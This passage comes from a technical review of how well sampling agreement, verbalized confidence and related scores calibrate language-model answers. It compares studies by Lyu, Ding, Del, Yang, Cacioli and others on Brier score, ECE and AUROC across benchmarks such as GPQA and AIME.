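Simple statistics predict a curve of this shape. If the majority answer has a true share p, random variation in n samples adds about p(1 − p)/n to the Brier score. For p = 0.75:

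| Samples | Added to the Brier score by sampling noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

Going from 20 samples to 40 doubles the compute and reduces the error by about 0.005. The formula ignores the chance that the majority answer in a small sample is the wrong one, and it doesn't account for any gap between p and accuracy. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how much the model agrees with itself, but it can't correct agreement that is too high relative to accuracy.

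### The conflict over chain of thought

Lyu and colleagues found that writing out an explanation before the answer improved calibration, which seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that it broke calibration in base models. Lyu and colleagues' preprint reports the improvement for every model except LLaMA-7B. The AAAI version, which adds the Olmo models, limits the claim mainly to larger models. It reports a clear benefit for the three OpenAI models, LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-70B and both Mistral models, but not for LLaMA-7B or the three Olmo models.

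The choice of metric explains some of this. Lyu and colleagues rely mainly on the Brier score, which rewards accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a model answering directly has 30% agreement on every question and is right 30% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. With chain of thought, it has 75% agreement on every question and is right 97% of the time. Its ECE rises to 0.22, but its Brier score improves to 0.08. A paper using the Brier score would correctly report an improvement, while one using ECE would correctly report worse calibration.

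The accuracy figures in the preprint give a rough idea of how much this matters. The last two columns below are calculated from them, and show the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, chain of thought | Constant's score, standard prompt | Constant's score, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 57.1% | 81.3% | 0.245 | 0.152 |
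| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.9% | 77.6% | 0.228 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 88.3% | 0.164 | 0.103 |
| LLaMA-7B | 40.1% | 56.4% | 0.240 | 0.246 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.2% | 66.8% | 0.245 | 0.222 |
| LLaMA-70B | 58.0% | 82.0% | 0.244 | 0.148 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.9% | 73.5% | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 43.7% | 63.6% | 0.246 | 0.232 |

For Codex and LLaMA-70B, higher accuracy alone would lower the score by more than 0.09. LLaMA-7B is the only one of these eight models for which the constant's score does not improve, because its accuracy crosses 50%. It is also the only one whose actual Brier score did not benefit from explanations. This match suggests that accuracy accounts for much of the reported gain.

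Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though. Lyu and colleagues also chart ECE for each prompting style and describe its trends as similar to those of the Brier score. ECE gives no direct credit for accuracy or discrimination, so in their tests reasoning does seem to have brought confidence and accuracy closer together. (The chart averages agreement, entropy and FSD, so it doesn't show the effect on agreement alone.)

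Temperature could explain the rest. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that chain of thought makes sampled answers more uniform, so agreement rises along with accuracy. The effect on calibration depends on which rises more and on how well calibrated the model was before. At temperature 1, a base model that answers directly is already calibrated. If reasoning raises its accuracy more than its agreement, it becomes underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed. At 0.4, the same model would probably start overconfident, and the same gain in accuracy would reduce its calibration error. The lower temperature would also increase agreement among its chains of reasoning, which were too varied at temperature 1.

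This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tests it. A test would sample one base model at both temperatures, with and without chain of thought, and score agreement alone. Differences between the models also matter. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had been through preference tuning, so it is unsurprising that they benefited from reasoning, since the post-trained Qwen3 models also had much lower calibration error with chain of thought. The conflict is in the results for models such as LLaMA-70B and Mistral-7B. The tasks differ as well, since Nakkiran and colleagues tested chain of thought only on maths. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes calibration in longer, multi-step reasoning as an open question.

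### Choosing a measure

Lyu and colleagues recommend agreement for models without preference tuning, with FSD as a good second choice if the model is instruction-tuned. For models with both instruction and preference tuning, they recommend FSD or entropy-based consistency.

The theory gives a reason for the first half of this advice. Agreement estimates the probability that a base model gives to its top answer, and pretraining should calibrate that probability. FSD subtracts the runner-up's share, so it would be too low for a calibrated model, but the subtraction can usefully correct for overconfidence. Entropy-based consistency is often lower than agreement too. On this account, the two measures may not detect anything about a tuned model that agreement misses, and rescaling agreement with some labelled questions might work just as well.

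The evidence for the rule is thin. Two pairs of models, from Mistral and Olmo, show the effect of instruction tuning, and a single Olmo pair shows the effect of preference tuning. In the Olmo preference-tuning pair, agreement went from the best of the three measures to the worst, as the rule predicts, but the differences were small. After preference tuning, agreement's Brier score was only 0.015 worse than that of the best measure, entropy-based consistency. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 also fit the rule, but there were no untuned versions to compare them with.

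The best consistency measure also depends on the task. Entropy-based consistency did best on CLUTRR for every model, tuned or not, while agreement usually did best on planning. Lyu and colleagues warn that their recommendations may not apply universally.

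## Tests by other researchers and on later models

Lyu and colleagues tested P(True) only on Codex, and their logit confidence covered the whole output, not just the answer. At almost the same time, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) filled both gaps for maths in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*. They drew 16 samples per question on GSM8K and on MathQA, a set of 2,985 multiple-choice problems. Their main tests used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral.

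Agreement had a better Brier score than P(True) and both kinds of logit confidence in all eight pairings of model and dataset. These are the GSM8K results (lower is better):

| Model | Brier, agreement | Brier, P(True) | Brier, logits over the answer | ECE, agreement | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.488 | 0.148 | 0.127 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.180 | 0.407 | 0.458 | 0.163 | 0.406 |
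| Mixtral | 0.156 | 0.201 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 0.070 |
| Mixtral-instruct | 0.086 | 0.198 | 0.238 | 0.085 | 0.195 |

Restricting logits to the answer's tokens did not save them. On GSM8K it made the Brier score worse for three of the four models.

P(True) had the lower ECE on both base models. The researchers discount this result because most of P(True)'s values fell into a few bins, and a nearly constant confidence can have a low ECE without being informative. The objection is fair, but agreement's own ECE of 0.173 on Mixtral is still poor. The cause may be the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues later found in base models using chain of thought. P(True) was also at a disadvantage on the instruction-tuned models, which got no worked examples, while the base models got eight.

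The study did not test verbalized confidence, which has since become the more important rival.

### Verbalized confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. They averaged the confidence stated in each sample over the samples that gave the majority answer, so verbalized confidence had the same number of samples as agreement. They also tested the plain mean of the two scores.

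These are the average AUROC values, on a scale of 100:

| Subject | Verbalized, 1 sample | Verbalized, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Science and technical subjects | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities and other | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

When both methods use the same number of samples, verbalized confidence does better than agreement in all three groups. Lyu and colleagues found agreement better, but they compared 40 samples with a single stated confidence. In a similarly unequal comparison here, agreement among eight samples also beats a single stated confidence in every row.

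Agreement did better than verbalized confidence on four individual tasks. Its lead was large on AIME, an American mathematics competition (90.0 against 81.7), and on law (66.8 against 59.4), but under one point on physics and engineering. The AIME result is based on 60 problems, and Del and colleagues found that a simpler request for confidence greatly improved the verbalized score there. The AIME result also obscures agreement's deficit on the other two maths tasks, where verbalized confidence led by about seven points.

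Agreement performs poorly partly because it can take only a few values. With two samples it can only be 50% or 100%, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. On GSM8K, Qwen3's agreement reached only 59.7 even with eight samples, presumably because the eight answers were nearly always the same. Long reasoning may make this worse, since a model can try and discard several solutions within one sample. With the same total number of tokens, gpt-oss-20b's agreement was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

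Stated confidence can break these ties, which would explain why combining the two scores helps so much. In every subject group, the combined score from two samples beat either score alone from eight. Almost any weighting of the two scores did about as well as an equal one. The scores were least correlated when there were few samples. They were also less correlated in mathematics than in other subjects, and combining them helped most there.

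None of this directly contradicts Lyu and colleagues, because AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and they report neither Brier scores nor ECE.

### High agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for agreement. It uses 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They took 50 samples per question at temperature 1, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

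On GPQA, gpt-4.1's average agreement was 89%, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. As a confidence measure, agreement had an ECE of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.42, far worse than the Brier score of 0.25 from always reporting 50%. Agreement was at least 80% on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong, compared with 52% of all answers, so selecting for high agreement barely lowered the error rate.

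The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better on the same questions. It was right 52% of the time with an average agreement of 82%, and its agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.35 against 0.20). In a separate comparison, gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompts had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22, and 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran gpt-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, meaning at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the samples correct. An average of only 2.5 people ran each question under each condition, but each wrote their own prompt, so the repeated errors are unlikely to be due to the wording of a particular prompt.

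Some of the agreement reflected a preference for certain answer positions, which can make agreement high regardless of the options' content. Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions and sampled again. The majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 56% of questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with mini. Both models chose D about 15% of the time wherever the right answer was, compared with about 25% for an unbiased model.

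A smaller test on 50 GPQA questions compared agreement with other confidence scores for gpt-4.1-mini:

| Score | Correlation with correctness | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Verbalized confidence, mean of ten | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The differences between the single scores are well within the margin of error, and the verbalized figures cover only the 39 questions for which the software could extract a stated confidence. The combined ranking's low ECE is also less impressive than it looks, because ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 average 0.5. That is close to mini's accuracy on GPQA, so the ranks would have a fairly good ECE even if they carried little information.

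Ding then tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. Opus 4.7, the top model of the three, had the highest agreement (94% on average) and the worst ECE (0.35). It was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models also tended to make the same mistakes as gpt-4.1. When Sonnet and gpt-4.1 were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance given how often each model chose each letter.

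### How far to trust the 48% figure

The accuracies in Ding's study look low. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 49.7% on GPQA Diamond for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off, which is slightly above Ding's figure for gpt-4.1. They measured 67.0% for gpt-oss-20b, also a small model, which is above Ding's figure for Claude Opus 4.7. With only 48 questions, the Claude result could be due to chance, but the gpt-4.1 result needs another explanation.

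Bad prompts from individual students can't fully explain the results. Ding ran gpt-4.1 and mini again on 48 questions with one fixed prompt, and both were right 48% of the time. The students' prompts may still have contributed, as may Ding's decision to mark as wrong any output that the software could not read.

Mistakes in the answer key may also explain some of the confident errors. Ding reports that a minority of the GPQA items appear ambiguous or mislabelled, and gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six of 46 shared questions wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably finds the right answer is scored as confidently wrong. The real error rate at high agreement could then be well below 48%.

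The comparison between gpt-4.1 and mini is more robust because both models answered the same questions and were graded with the same answer key. In the rerun with a fixed prompt, gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than mini's did (89% against 82%), but they were no more accurate. This fits the theory that post-training can make a model's answers less varied without improving them, though Ding did not test the cause.

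### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling exposes random error. If a model sometimes slips in its arithmetic, the slips lead to different answers and agreement falls. But if it has learned a false fact or misreads the question the same way every time, the samples agree on the wrong answer.

More samples don't help with the second kind of error. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 95% of the time. The expected penalty in the Brier score is the square of 0.95 plus a small term for sampling noise:

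With 5 samples: 0.9025 + 0.0475 / 5 = 0.912

With 40 samples: 0.9025 + 0.0475 / 40 = 0.904

Using eight times the computation reduces the penalty by less than 1%. Entropy-based consistency and FSD don't solve the problem either, since both are also high when nearly all the samples match. This weakness probably explains much of the failure on CLUTRR in the 2024 comparison, where agreement was far above accuracy.

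Asking a second model could help if its mistakes were independent, but Ding's Claude results suggest that they often aren't. Stated confidence could also help, because a model may express doubt about an answer it gives every time. Del and colleagues got gains from combining the scores, which suggests that this happens.

Stated confidence is not a dependable check, however. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for their confidence and later let them commit to the answer or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUROC for correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68, barely better than chance in some cases.

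### Predicting how often a model succeeds

Yang and colleagues propose that confidence should predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts, rather than whether one answer is right. They call the match between confidence and this success rate "capability calibration".

If μ is the success rate on a question and s is the confidence, the score is the average of (s − μ)². It is related to the ordinary Brier score as follows:

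capability Brier score = expected ordinary Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ)

The subtracted term is the part of the ordinary score that comes from the randomness of the model's output. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on a question and reports a confidence of 0.6 has an expected ordinary score of 0.24, but it gets a perfect capability score of 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

The success rate, μ, is more useful for decisions such as how many attempts to make. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Yang and colleagues tried to predict this chance for Qwen3-8B with 64 attempts on 500 competition maths problems. Predictions based on certain knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. Predictions from a probe, a small linear model trained to predict the success rate from Qwen3's internal activations, had an error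 of 0.013.

The study also compares the Brier scores of agreement and verbalized confidence in three recent models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on seven datasets. It uses 100 samples per question to estimate the success rate. Agreement over 20 samples scored better than verbalized confidence in 19 of the 21 pairings of model and dataset. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, for example, agreement scored 0.107 and verbalized confidence scored 0.409 (lower is better). The two exceptions were gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA and on the competition maths problems.

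Three things make this less decisive than it sounds:

- **The question put to the model.** The prompt asked how likely the model was to answer the question correctly. It did not show the model an answer to judge, as Lyu and colleagues did.
- **The scale.** The researchers also rescaled verbalized confidence using questions with known answers. Agreement, which they left unadjusted, was then ahead in only 13 of the 21 pairings, and in three of the seven for gpt-oss-20b.
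- **The target.** When the majority answer is right, its share of the samples is an estimate of the success rate itself. Agreement of 60% then matches a success rate of 60% and has almost no penalty, whereas the ordinary Brier score would penalise it for being underconfident about a correct majority answer.

Agreement is still a poor measure of confidence under the new target when errors are consistent. If 90% of the samples give the same wrong answer, confidence is 0.9 but the success rate is at most 0.1, so the squared error is at least 0.64. On GPQA with Olmo, agreement over 20 samples scored 0.208, hardly better than the 0.213 expected from picking confidence values at random. Yang and colleagues name wrong majority answers as the method's main limitation.

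Agreement also had a problem with gpt-oss-20b on the competition maths problems. Its score got slightly worse with more samples and ended at 0.059. The model's average success rate was 95.7%, so wrong majorities and sampling noise together could account for less than 0.05 of this score. The rest may come from equivalent answers in different notation, which lower agreement if the software treats them as different.

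### Training a model to state its success rate

Sampling 20 or 40 times for every question takes a lot of compute, so some researchers do the sampling once, during training, and teach the model to state the result in a single reply. The training target in these studies is the share of samples that are correct, which, unlike agreement, requires an answer key. A model trained to state its agreement would learn to state high confidence in errors it makes consistently.

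*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a confidence based on its repeated answers. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The confidence it should state for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers.

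The planned experiment failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every example with a low target, so the model learned to output 95% confidence regardless of the question.

After seeing the first result, Cacioli changed the training to use all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the model's token probabilities. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, AUROC was 0.501, so practising the format alone does not explain the improvement.

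The rescued model was still poorly calibrated. It gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% on nearly every question, and these answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18 and a Brier score of about 0.21. Accuracy was also still down, at 49.7%. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample score that the training was meant to compress. However, that score is a count of correct answers, which requires the answer key, so its AUROC doesn't show how well agreement between samples would do.

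A larger study by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, deals with the shortage of intermediate targets. They sampled 50 answers per maths question from Qwen3-8B. The target for each answer was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learned to state low confidence on its wrong answers, but the training did not reward it for reproducing the reasoning that led to them.

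On eight maths benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.344 to 0.142 and the Brier score from 0.332 to 0.173, while AUROC rose from 71.9 to 79.9. Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.5%. The benefit carried over only partly to general questions outside the training domain, where ECE improved from 0.469 to 0.255 but AUROC worsened from 65.7 to 61.2. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration lowered ECE to 0.086 on maths and 0.182 on the general questions, and raised AUROC to 86.3 and 71.3 respectively.

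Such training moves most of the computation from each user's question to a single round of preparation, which took about 147 GPU-hours of sampling in this case. Unlike agreement, it requires questions with known answers and access to the model's weights. Wang, Luo and colleagues did not compare the trained model's confidence with plain agreement. Their "self-consistency" score averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer, so it doesn't show whether the confidence stated in one reply from the trained model can match the vote share across many samples.
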